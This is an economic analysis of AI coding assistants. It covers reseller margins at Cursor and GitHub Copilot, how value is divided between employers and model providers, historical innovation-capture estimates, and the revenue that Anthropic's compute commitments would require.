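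## Can companies that resell other firms' models make money?

Anthropic pays for the computing when a developer uses Claude Code, but when a developer uses a Claude model inside Cursor, Cursor pays Anthropic's price for the tokens, which includes any profit Anthropic makes on them. Companies that resell models this way have reportedly lost money on their customers, sometimes a great deal. Those losses could mean that developers pay less for coding assistants than the computing costs, or only that the profit goes to the companies that own the models.

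### Buying from a competitor

A reseller's largest cost is usually what it pays its supplier for models, and the supplier may sell its own coding assistant. Tunguz, an investor, argues that success in agentic coding requires computing power, models and a way to reach customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all three, while Cursor mainly had the customers.

A supplier can also withdraw its models. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its models in 2025 after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool.

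Resellers have an advantage in being able to offer whichever model is best. Michels and colleagues found that almost every serious coding tool works with several companies' models, and that no model had remained the usual choice for more than about six months since June 2024. But switching lowers a reseller's costs only if its customers accept a cheaper model.

GitHub is less exposed than Cursor because its owner, Microsoft, runs OpenAI's models on its own servers. Copilot's tokens may therefore cost Microsoft much less than the list price.

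### Ten customers at $20

Suppose a reseller charges ten customers $20 a month each. Nine of them use tokens that cost the reseller $8, and the tenth runs agents all day and uses tokens that cost $200.

Revenue: 10 × $20 = $200

Cost: 9 × $8 + $200 = $272

Loss: $272 − $200 = $72

The reseller makes $12 on each of nine customers, $108 in total, and loses $180 on the tenth. Adding customers doesn't help if the mix stays the same, since a thousand of them would lose it $7,200. What matters is the share of heavy users. If p is the price, a the cost of a light user and b the cost of a heavy one, the plan breaks even when the share of heavy users is

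h = (p − a) ÷ (b − a) = 12 ÷ 192 = 6.25%.

So the reseller needs 15 light users for each heavy one. Before agents, the heaviest user might have cost $30 instead of $200, and the same plan would have made $98.

Raising the price to the average cost of $27.20 may not work either, because of what economists call adverse selection. The light users get the least from the plan, so they are the most likely to leave. If three of them do, the average cost of serving the remaining seven customers rises to $35.43, and the reseller has to raise the price again.

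Raising prices is even harder for a reseller whose supplier sells its own assistant. If computing costs the model maker a quarter of its list price, it can charge the same ten customers $20 each, spend $68 serving them and earn $132. The reseller can't charge $28 without losing customers to its own supplier. This is called a margin squeeze, and it can happen even if the supplier doesn't intend it.

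### Ways to stop the loss

The table applies several remedies to the ten customers. It assumes that nobody leaves and that they want as many tokens as before.

| Remedy | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $272 | −$72 |
| Limit each customer to $20 of tokens | $200 | $92 | +$108 |
| $20 of credits each, more at list price | $380 | $272 | +$108 |
| The same credits, shared among all ten | $272 | $272 | $0 |
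| Send half the heavy user's work to a model that costs 90% less | $200 | $182 | +$18 |
| Do half of everyone's work on the seller's own model, at a quarter of the cost | $200 | $170 | +$30, before training |
| Charge for every token, at list price plus 10% | $299 | $272 | +$27 |

Limits are profitable in theory, but they drive away the customers who value the product most. Credits are as profitable as limits only because nine customers pay for $12 of tokens that they never use. If all ten customers work for one company and can share their credits, the heavy user takes the others' unused credits and the profit disappears.

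Full metering removes the risk of a loss on any customer, but it also removes most of the profit on light users, who now pay $8.80 instead of $20. Customers can avoid the 10% markup by buying tokens directly from the model maker. A reseller that charges more than list price therefore has to offer something worth the extra money, such as a better editor or a choice of models.

A reseller can lower its cost per token by training its own model, but it has to pay for the training regardless of how many customers use the model. If a reseller spends $1 billion a year on tokens and moves half of that work to its own model, which costs a quarter as much to run, it saves $375 million a year. A reseller a tenth of the size would save $37.5 million, which might not cover the cost of training. Gross margin would improve in both cases, even if the savings didn't cover training, because it excludes that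 cost.

### GitHub Copilot

TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly losing huge amounts of money on GitHub Copilot* summarises the best-known report of a loss, published by the Wall Street Journal in 2023. An unnamed person familiar with the company said that Copilot lost an average of $20 per user per month in early 2023, and that some users cost it up to $80 a month. If every user paid the individual price of $10 a month, the average user cost $30 a month to serve.

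GitHub denied the figures. In November 2023 its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, said that Copilot cost less to run per user than GitHub charged (Albergotti 2023, *GitHub’s AI coding assistant, Copilot, is a moneymaker*). He credited faster chips, better-optimised models and smarter software. Albergotti thought that Copilot was also sending simple requests to smaller models. GitHub had added a chat feature without raising prices, which Albergotti took as a sign that it could afford to.

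That last inference is weak, because a company may accept losses to grow. Both accounts could also be true, since costs may have fallen during the year and the average loss may count students and others who paid nothing. One anonymous source and one executive with a stake in the product aren't enough to establish what Copilot earned in 2023, and both were describing a product that mostly completed lines of code.

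Copilot still charged per request when agents arrived. Willison points out that the agents' long sessions therefore cut directly into GitHub's margin. In April 2026 GitHub introduced limits on tokens per session and per week. It also began requiring businesses to buy Copilot through its sales staff, and said this was to keep the service reliable.

Later that month GitHub announced usage-based billing from 1 June and called the old pricing "no longer sustainable". This is better evidence of a cost problem than the 2023 report, because it comes from the company itself. But GitHub was also justifying what amounted to a price rise for heavy users, and absorbing a cost can reduce a company's profit without causing a loss.

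Seat prices stayed the same, and each seat came with monthly credits equal to its price. Users who ran out could no longer continue on a cheaper model. Businesses could share credits among their staff, which helps them at GitHub's expense, as the fourth row of the table shows. To soften the change, GitHub gave existing business customers $30 or $70 of monthly credits until the end of August. In September these allowances fell to $19 and $39, cuts of 37% and 44%.

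Many users were shocked. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some had used up a month's credits in less than a day, and that GitHub's own tool had priced some people's earlier monthly use at thousands of dollars. People with such bills are the most likely to post them, so they don't represent the average user, but their complaints are plausible. At the prices Michels and colleagues give for Opus 4.8, a leading model that summer, the session of 50 calls described earlier would cost about $4.67. The $10 plan would pay for two such sessions a month and the $39 plan for eight.

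In June GitHub (2026) added budgets for individual users and upgrades to a larger plan, Copilot Max. Microsoft doesn't report Copilot's profit separately, so the new billing's effect on Copilot's margin is unknown. But the credits buy tokens at list price, and Microsoft probably pays less than that for many of them, so heavy users should no longer cause large losses.

### Cursor

Cursor, which the startup Anysphere launched in 2023, had the same problem but no parent company that owned data centres. In June 2025 it replaced its limits on requests with an allowance of tokens at API prices. According to the job site Simplify, $20 then bought about 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, or about nine cents each. Some users ran out after a few prompts and received unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for charges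 from 16 June to 4 July.

The new pricing did not make Cursor profitable. Developments Today's *Cursor’s reported fundraising points to a new phase*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Cursor's gross margins were negative until shortly before April 2026. By April, Cursor had a slight gross profit. The Next Web (2026) attributes the improvement to Composer, a coding model that Cursor launched in November 2025, and to cheaper outside models.

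Sacra adds that Cursor made a gross profit on large companies but still lost money on individual developers. Large companies provided about 60% of revenue. If Cursor's overall gross margin was 2% and its margin on everyone else was −30%, its margin on large companies was about 23%. These reports rest on unpublished figures. A slight gross profit also would not have covered salaries or the training of Composer.

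Competition from its supplier, Anthropic, gave Cursor another reason to build its own model. An employee quoted in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* said that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's executives had reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was mostly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. Truell had told staff at an urgent meeting in January that the company must develop its own models.

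Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a free Chinese model, and says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5 itself. In July it began selling a plan in India for about $7, a third of the usual price. *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* (Popa, 2026) attributes the low price to the absence of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cursor could hardly have charged so little while paying list price for every token, though this doesn't prove that the plan makes money.

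Cursor still needed far more computing to train and run models. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, got the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, 2026). SpaceX completed the purchase in August, paying in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). Cursor said SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were "more economical to run" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*).

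SpaceX's price for Cursor was about 22 times the company's reported annualized revenue of $2.7 billion, so current profits do not explain it. SpaceX valued Cursor's access to expert programmers, and Musk said that training on Cursor's data had improved xAI's Grok models. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok among its models in November.

Cursor's sale to SpaceX led OpenAI to announce in August that it would end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. The decision also removed OpenAI's models from a rival to its own coding assistant, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026)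 notes that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. OpenAI would then keep the token sales, and Cursor would provide only the editor.

OpenAI gave up revenue as well. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), citing WIRED, puts the partnership at over $1 billion a year by the spring. Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Probably either use of OpenAI's models had fallen since the spring or the two companies were measuring different things. Otherwise, Cursor would have been paying OpenAI more than a third of its revenue to handle about 5% of its traffic.

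Cursor's cheaper supply is not secure either. In November it told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### Who ends up with the profit?

A reseller can lose money even if customers pay more than the product costs to provide, because much of the reseller's cost may be its supplier's profit. The table combines the two companies' results for the ten customers, before salaries and training.

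| Model maker's computing cost, as a share of list price | Model maker | Reseller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$245 | −$72 | +$173 |
| 25% | +$204 | −$72 | +$132 |
| 50% | +$136 | −$72 | +$64 |
| 80% | +$54 | −$72 | −$18 |

The reseller and the model maker together lose money only if computing costs more than 74% of list price. Estimates of Anthropic's computing costs range from about a tenth to a little over half of list price, so a reseller could lose heavily on a plan that was profitable for the two firms combined.

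However, some of the model maker's profit in this example comes from the reseller's investors, who cover the $72. If the reseller starts charging for every token and the heavy user leaves, the model maker's sales fall from $272 to $72. Anthropic's early revenue may have depended on such support, if Cursor really provided nearly half of it while losing money on its customers. That support matters much less now, because even if Cursor had spent its entire $2.7 billion a year on Claude, that would be only 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

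Owning a model improves a company's margin on each customer but doesn't guarantee a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, which left it with a gross margin of 43%. Cursor's gross margin was negative at the time. But OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development, a cost that a pure reseller avoids.

The model's owner does not always get the profit. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to −50% by June 2026 as model costs rose (Constantin, 2026, in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Cursor's margin had also turned positive with help from a Kimi model. A supplier can take most of a reseller's revenue only while its model is so much better than the free ones that customers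 insist on it.

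## How is the value divided between buyers and providers?

When Cursor loses money on a customer who uses Claude, Anthropic may still profit from the same tokens. We therefore have to compare what the employer paying for a coding assistant gains with what all its suppliers gain together. Nobody has measured both sides for the same customers, but a calculation for a single developer suggests the range. Providers probably keep around a twentieth of the value at an ordinary subscription price, but they can keep most of it when a developer runs up very large bills for agents.

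### One developer, two bills

Suppose a developer costs an employer $200,000 a year, including overheads, and produces work worth exactly that much. A coding assistant for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, pays for itself if it makes the work 1.2% more valuable. If it makes the work 10% more valuable, the gain is $20,000, and the employer keeps $17,600 after paying for the subscription. A provider with a gross margin of 40% spends $1,440 serving the developer and keeps $960, which is 5% of the $18,560 the two gain together.

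If the developer uses agents heavily and the employer pays $18,000 a year for tokens, the assistant must make the work 9% more valuable for the employer to break even. At a 10% gain, the employer keeps $2,000 and the provider keeps $7,200, or 78% of their combined gain.

| Gain in value | Worth per year | Buyer keeps, $2,400 bill | Provider's share | Buyer keeps, $18,000 bill | Provider's share |
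|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$2,400 | no joint gain | −$18,000 | no joint gain |
| 2% | $4,000 | $1,600 | 38% | −$14,000 | no joint gain |
| 10% | $20,000 | $17,600 | 5% | $2,000 | 78% |
| 30% | $60,000 | $57,600 | 2% | $42,000 | 15% |

The provider earns $960 on the smaller bill and $7,200 on the larger one in every row, even when the buyer loses money. Its share of the value falls as the assistant becomes more useful, because the price stays the same. A developer who uses $18,000 of tokens probably gains more than one who uses $2,400, so an employer whose bill rises is unlikely to stay in the same row.

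A bill of $18,000 is six times the top of the range that Anthropic gives for average company spending on Claude Code. But spending can rise quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain as saying that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling "almost every other month". At that rate, a bill of $200 a month per developer would pass $1,500 within six months. For a company with 20,000 developers, which Wang says is a common size among these clients, spending would rise from $48 million a year to more than $360 million.

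The 40% margin is an assumption. If the provider kept 70% of its revenue after serving customers, which is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, its share at a 10% gain would be 9% on the small bill and 86% on the large one. These shares leave out the costs of training and research. With an operating margin of 8%, roughly Anthropic's in the third quarter without the donation charge, the provider would keep $192 of the $2,400, about 1% of the value left after all its costs.

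### Which gain is realistic?

Uber failed to measure any benefit from its spending, according to The Next Web, and Chen and Stratton's August estimates show no significant rise in resolved issues or in "epics", the larger projects and features that issues belong to. Both results are consistent with no gain, but a company could easily fail to notice a gain of 2%, which would still cover a $2,400 subscription.

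In METR's late-2025 trial, new participants needed 4% less time per task with AI. If tasks like these take up half of a developer's week, the developer gets about 2% more done. The true gain is probably higher, because the trial had selection problems and better agents have become available since.

The best-supported estimate of the gain for companies in late 2026 is 10%. In their November revision, Chen and Stratton estimated that the number of finished tasks rose by 13.7%, but the gain in value is probably somewhat smaller because the additional tasks were presumably less urgent.

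The main evidence for 30% is the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, who added together the effects of three generations of tools and estimated that releases rose by that much. Technical workers' valuations in METR's survey suggest a similar gain. But the study covered mostly public projects and the survey respondents may have exaggerated, so 30% is optimistic for an average developer at a company.

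The typical employer probably keeps most of the value at $2,400, even if the true gain is well below 10%. An employer paying $18,000 benefits only if its heavy users gain at least 9%, and existing studies don't report results for such users separately.

### The last dollar and the last developer

An employer can gain from its total spending on tokens while losing money on part of it. Suppose the first $2,400 of tokens makes the developer's work 8% more valuable, because the developer uses them where they help most. The other $15,600 goes on long agent sessions that add only 2%. In total, the employer spends $18,000 and gains $20,000. If it capped spending at $2,400, it would keep $13,600 instead of $2,000, and the provider's profit would fall from $7,200 to $960. The two together would still be $5,360 better off, because the additional sessions use $9,360 of computing to produce $4,000 of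 value.

Data from Jellyfish show that the marginal cost of a merged pull request can be well above the average cost. In the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent least on tokens used about $3 worth each and merged an average of 11 pull requests. The fifth who spent most used $1,822 worth each and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the average cost per merged pull request at $0.28 for the lowest group and $89.32 for the highest. But the highest group used $1,819 more per developer to merge 12 more pull requests, so each additional one cost about $152.

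Even that figure is too low if busy developers use more tokens and would merge more pull requests anyway. If the tokens caused only 25% of the difference, each additional pull request cost $606. That could still be a good deal, because a developer who costs $50,000 a quarter and merges 23 pull requests in that time costs the employer about $2,200 per pull request. The tokens are a bad deal only if the additional pull requests are much less useful than the rest, and the data don't show that they are.

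The same problem arises when a firm extends a tool to more people. Suppose an assistant would make 20 of a company's 100 developers 30% more productive, 30 of them 5% more productive and the other 50 only 1% more productive. The company first gives it to the 50 who benefit most, and their average gain is 15%. Applying that average to all 100 developers gives a value of $3 million a year, but the true total is $1.6 million. A 1% gain is worth $2,000 a year per developer, less than the $2,400 price, so the company would lose $20,000 a year by buying the assistant for the other 50.

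Estimates for whole firms can instead understate the value of the tool if they are compared with the cost of one user's subscription. If output rises by 10% across a company where only half of the developers use the assistant, the average user may have gained 20%.

The result is also hard to extend to every developer in the economy. A single company that produces 10% more software can sell it at about the present price, but if every company produced 10% more, the price would probably fall and the additional software would be worth less than existing software.

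### What innovators usually keep

Innovators have normally kept very little of the value they create. The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose work NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises. Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. (The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites the result as around 3%.)

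Nordhaus reasoned that when productivity rises, prices fall almost as fast as costs if customers capture most of the benefit. If innovators capture most of it, their profits rise and prices fall little. He counted as innovators' gains only profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking. He estimated that innovators captured 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that these extra profits then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the original.

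The two numbers combine roughly as follows. Suppose an innovation brings the same benefit every year forever, the innovator captures a fraction α of it at first, and the captured profit shrinks at rate λ. With a discount rate r, the innovator's share of the total benefit is

share = α × r ÷ (r + λ).

With α = 7%, λ = 20% and a discount rate of 9%, the share is 2.2%.

The provider's 5% share in the example with the $2,400 bill covers a single year, so the comparable figure is Nordhaus's 7%, which is close. After subtracting the costs of training and research, the provider's share was about 1%. For a typical subscriber, the value therefore seems to be divided much as it is for other innovations, but the provider's share may be far higher for a developer with an $18,000 bill.

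The provider's profits may also shrink faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that a typical frontier model on the marketplace OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. Because the market grew about twelvefold in a model's first year, the model's revenue in dollars fell much less than its share. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the model's dollar revenue would have fallen by an estimated 67% to 78%.

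A company also carries knowledge, data and methods from each model into the next, so it doesn't lose everything when a model becomes obsolete. The study finds that a company's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year. If profits shrank that quickly and the company captured 7% at first, the formula would give a lifetime share of around 1%.

On the other hand, the first-year share could be well above 7%. Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different industries. Nobody can charge much for public knowledge such as better weather forecasting methods, while strong patents let drug companies keep a large part of the benefit. Makers of closed models keep their work secret and can charge for every token. If they captured 30% at first and the profits shrank at a rate of 60% a year, the formula would give 3.9%, not far from the historical average.

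Investors have overestimated how much of the value of innovations goes to the companies that make them before. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in the value of American technology companies between 1995 and 2000, close to $6 trillion, would have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the benefit of their innovations. His historical estimates implied a rise of only $400 billion.

### The next best assistant

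A provider can charge a customer for its assistant's advantage over the alternatives, rather than for its full value. Suppose the best assistant makes a developer's work 10% more valuable, the second best, made by a rival, makes it 9.5% more valuable, and each costs $1,440 a year to serve. If the rival sells at cost, the better one can charge at most $2,440, which is the rival's price plus the $1,000 its advantage is worth. So the $2,400 price in the first example is about what we would expect if the best assistant were only half a percentage point better than the second best.

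If the two were identical, each company would undercut the other until the price reached $1,440 and neither had anything left to pay for training. Economists call this outcome the Bertrand paradox. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, argues that AI models come unusually close to it, because leading models perform similarly and cost their makers similar amounts, and customers can easily switch between them. The paper compares AI with earlier industries that built expensive infrastructure, including telecoms and airlines, where competition or regulation usually left the builders with little profit. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit.

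Some evidence suggests that competition between providers is growing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. This is equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized competitors to about five, though the study had to estimate market shares without sales data. It also finds that prices for economy and mid-tier models fell steadily, while the makers of flagship models could still charge a large premium for reasoning ability.

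Companies compete mostly by releasing better models, and seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money. Buyers get the benefit when they switch to the newer models.

Anthropic's margin in 2026 shows that competition had not yet pushed prices down to the cost of computing. Narayanan and Kapur expect that to happen once models improve more slowly. Noah Smith is less sure. In December 2025, he suggested that AI might become a vital business with low margins, like airlines or solar power. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, he still thinks this is possible, but says that the rise of coding agents has changed the outlook for competition and profit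 in AI.

Open-weight models limit prices even if the leading companies stop competing with each other. Suppose a developer whose work is worth $200,000 a year could use a model some months behind the frontier for $200 a year and gain 8%. The employer would be $15,800 better off, so it should pay at most $4,200 for a frontier assistant that brings a 10% gain. It should pay $18,000 only if the frontier assistant makes the work at least 16.9% more valuable.

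According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a credible open-weight model can hold down prices even if nobody uses it, because customers could switch to it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, compare the price of a million output tokens from MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, at $1.15, with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the lower price doesn't help customers if the model fails at their task. A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote a proposal it cites, says that Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, adds that their makers might stop releasing them, especially if they catch up with the frontier. Either change would let frontier companies charge more.

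These limits on prices also depend on how easily customers can leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe switching models through an API as a change of configuration. Customers of the OpenRouter marketplace switch quickly, especially programmers. A frontier model loses half its share of programming tokens there in about nine weeks. In coding applications, a new frontier model typically becomes one of the ten most used the week it reaches the marketplace.

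Large companies face higher switching costs, such as security checks and retraining. If switching costs $1,000 per developer and a firm plans three years ahead, its current provider can charge about $333 more per developer each year than an equally good rival. Providers therefore have good reason to make switching harder, and Narayanan and Kapur expect them to do so by selling products that learn how a company works. One early example is Claude Tag, an agent that Anthropic launched in June 2026 to work with a whole team. A company that replaced such an agent would lose much of what the agent had learned, unless the provider let customers take that knowledge with them.

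Providers may also be able to learn more from customers' use of AI in coding than in other fields. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think AI companies will generally struggle to gain an advantage from use, because customers hold the relevant data and contracts often forbid training on it, but they name coding as a possible exception. A company whose assistant improved with every session could stay ahead of its rivals and keep charging a premium.

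### Scarce chips and tailored prices

A shortage of computing capacity can raise prices even when providers compete, because they can't serve everyone willing to cover the cost of the service. But the model makers may not keep the extra revenue. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that much of it goes to the few companies that make advanced chips and memory, including TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix. They cite projections that AI chips' share of the output of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced production processes, would rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026. If a shortage raised the cost of serving the subscriber who pays $2,400 by a quarter, from $1,440 to $1,800, and the provider couldn't raise its price, its profit would fall from $960 to $600.

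Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary because companies are building more capacity and finding ways to use less of it. If they are right, competition will matter more in the long run.

Cloud companies also take part of the provider's share when they sell its models. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16% on those sales. At that rate, the fee on a $2,400 subscription would be $384. If the 40% margin doesn't already account for the fee, the provider would keep $576 instead of $960.

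A provider can increase its share by charging customers different prices. In the company with 100 developers, the employer would not buy the assistant at $2,400 for the 50 who gain least, although each would gain $2,000 and cost $1,440 to serve. A limited plan at $1,800 would earn the employer $200 and the provider $360 for each of them. Price differences can therefore create value as well as move it from buyer to seller. But they also let the provider charge much more for the 20 developers who each gain $60,000.

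The provider can't see how much each developer gains, but token use is a rough guide. Usage-based billing charges the heaviest users most, and they often benefit most. *State of AI* finds that companies with important tasks will pay high prices while hobbyists look for cheap models, which makes it easier to sell different products to the two groups.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a provider with market power that can charge for access and for use. A fee for access, like a seat price, can keep some firms from adopting AI or entering a market. A fee for use raises the cost of everything a firm produces with AI. In the model, a monopolist typically charges both, and if a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist collects more through the other. GitHub also charges both kinds of fee, through seats and metered credits, although it has competitors.

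Providers could also charge for results, such as for each bug an agent fixes. Peterson notes that OpenAI's finance chief has proposed payment by outcome for scientific work. The price of a finished task could be closer to what a developer's time is worth than to the cost of tokens. But rivals could undercut that price too, so charging for results would raise the provider's share only if customers could not easily get the same results elsewhere.

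### Who ends up with the buyers' gain?

The employer in the first example keeps $17,600 per developer at first. If it sells software, competitors with the same assistant may soon force it to pass that gain on to its customers.

A company in this position may still be willing to pay up to $20,000 for the assistant, even though its profit is no higher than before anyone had one. If it alone gave up the assistant, its costs would rise, but it would still have to match its competitors' prices. A high willingness to pay therefore shows that the assistant is valuable to someone, but not that the company keeps the value.

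A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so cheaper development lowers the cost of creating software but barely changes the cost of supplying one more customer. An established seller therefore has little immediate reason to cut its price. At first, more companies can afford to enter the market, and existing ones can afford to add features. Users may get better software or more choice long before they see lower prices. The surge in new apps fits this pattern, although the new apps have found few users so far.

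Established companies can keep more of the gain if they reorganise their work well or if their customers find it hard to leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that firms able to redesign their work will collect much of the value, because doing so is harder than getting access to a good model. In software, a company that has solved its review problem could keep its advantage for some time, because competitors can buy the same assistant but can't quickly copy the way the company works.

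Many developers work for banks, retailers and other companies that write software for their own use. For these companies, the gain from coding assistants is lower costs or better service, and whether it reaches customers depends on competition in their own industries.

Developers may gain or lose, depending partly on how much more software customers buy when its price falls. Suppose assistants make all developers 10% more productive and competition lowers the price of software by a corresponding 9%. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, customers buy 5% more software and companies need about 5% fewer developers. If the elasticity is −2, customers buy 21% more and companies need 10% more developers. Pay would tend to fall in the first case and rise in the second. Chen and Stratton's estimates for engineers are too imprecise to show which is happening.

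Athey and Scott Morton warn that workers displaced by AI may see their real wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and may lose again if AI makers later raise prices, because this increases costs for the businesses that use AI. Their model covers AI in general and does not measure what has happened to programmers.

Developers who keep their jobs may also take part of the gain as free time or easier work. This part may be substantial where managers expect the same output as before, but it would shrink if they expected more.

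No study has traced the gain from coding assistants to profits, pay or software prices. In the short run, employers and their developers probably keep most of the buyers' share. Over several years, more of it is likely to reach software users, since nearly every software company can buy the same assistants.

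## What do these numbers imply for investment in AI?

If software users end up with most of the gain from coding assistants, their makers may invest less than would be best for society. But they can also invest too much, because they compete for the same customers and their profits don't reflect harm to outsiders. Anthropic has already ordered computing in the expectation that it will grow a lot. At its present margins, it needs revenue to average about $180 billion a year until the end of 2030 to pay for those orders. Coding alone probably can't bring in that much unless companies spend several times as much per developer as they do now.

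### Too little investment or too much?

A company invests when it expects to earn back more than it spends. Suppose a better model would cost $10 billion to develop and create $40 billion of value. A company that expected to keep 20% of that value would earn $8 billion, so it wouldn't build the model, even though the benefit is four times the cost. If it expected to keep 2.2%, Nordhaus's historical average, it would earn less than $1 billion. This gap between the total benefit and the company's share is the standard argument for patents, research grants and tax credits.

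Whether companies are investing too little in new assistants depends on the value that the next investment would add, so a large surplus from the assistants people already have doesn't prove underinvestment.

Competition can also make an investment worth more to a company than to society. In the earlier example, a provider charged $2,400 a year for a developer who cost $1,440 to serve, making a profit of $960. Suppose a rival develops a model that costs the same to serve and makes the developer's work $1,000 a year more valuable. If the first provider doesn't react, the rival can charge almost $3,400 and make a profit of about $1,960. Society gains only $1,000, because the other $960 is profit taken from the first provider, an effect economists call business stealing.

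Whether the rival invests too much then depends on what would have happened without the rival. Suppose its lead lasts six months and earns it $980 per developer. If the first provider would have released the same improvement six months later anyway, users gain only those six months, a benefit of $500 per developer. If the first provider could only copy the rival, and the improvement stays useful for five years, the benefit is $5,000. Companies tend to overinvest in the first case and underinvest in the second.

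The leading AI companies often release similar models within months of each other, which suggests that they duplicate much of each other's research. Some companies also copy their competitors. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and that some experts suspect much of it came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. The seller earns money from the tokens but may lose part of its lead.

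Overinvestment is more likely if companies expect a single winner. Suppose four companies compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit, and each has a 25% chance of winning it. Each can justify spending up to $25 billion, so together they might spend the whole $100 billion. If each overestimates its chance as 40%, they might spend $160 billion. Some of this spending would still benefit users, because four research programmes may succeed sooner than one and produce different products.

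A company in such a race also has little reason to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause only if several leading developers in different countries stopped on the same terms.

Some investors can profit even if the model maker earns little. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing and charge fees on its sales through their marketplaces. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a model maker's shares and the model maker spends that money on the cloud company's computing. If the cloud company makes a 30% margin on the computing, it earns $3 billion in profit, so the shares in effect cost it $7 billion. This discount encourages investment, but if the model maker fails, the cloud company loses both the value of its shares and a large customer.

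### Harm to people outside the market

Neither the company's profit nor its customers' surplus includes harm to other people. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop, earns its maker $12 billion after serving costs and gives users a surplus of $30 billion. Suppose also that criminals use it for cyberattacks that cost other people $50 billion. The maker gains $2 billion, but society loses $18 billion. A subsidy justified by the large user surplus would add to that loss.

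Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that such harm is possible. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is weak evidence of how likely or how large the harm would be.

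Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty allows them to give up some profit to prevent harm, but it doesn't specify how much, and it doesn't bind competitors who might then take the customers.

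### The revenue that Anthropic's commitments require

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030, which is four and a quarter years away:

$447.5 billion ÷ 4.25 = $105 billion a year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need

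$105 billion × 1.72 = $181 billion of revenue a year.

Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion.

The commitments have since grown slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That raises the required revenue by only about $2 billion a year.

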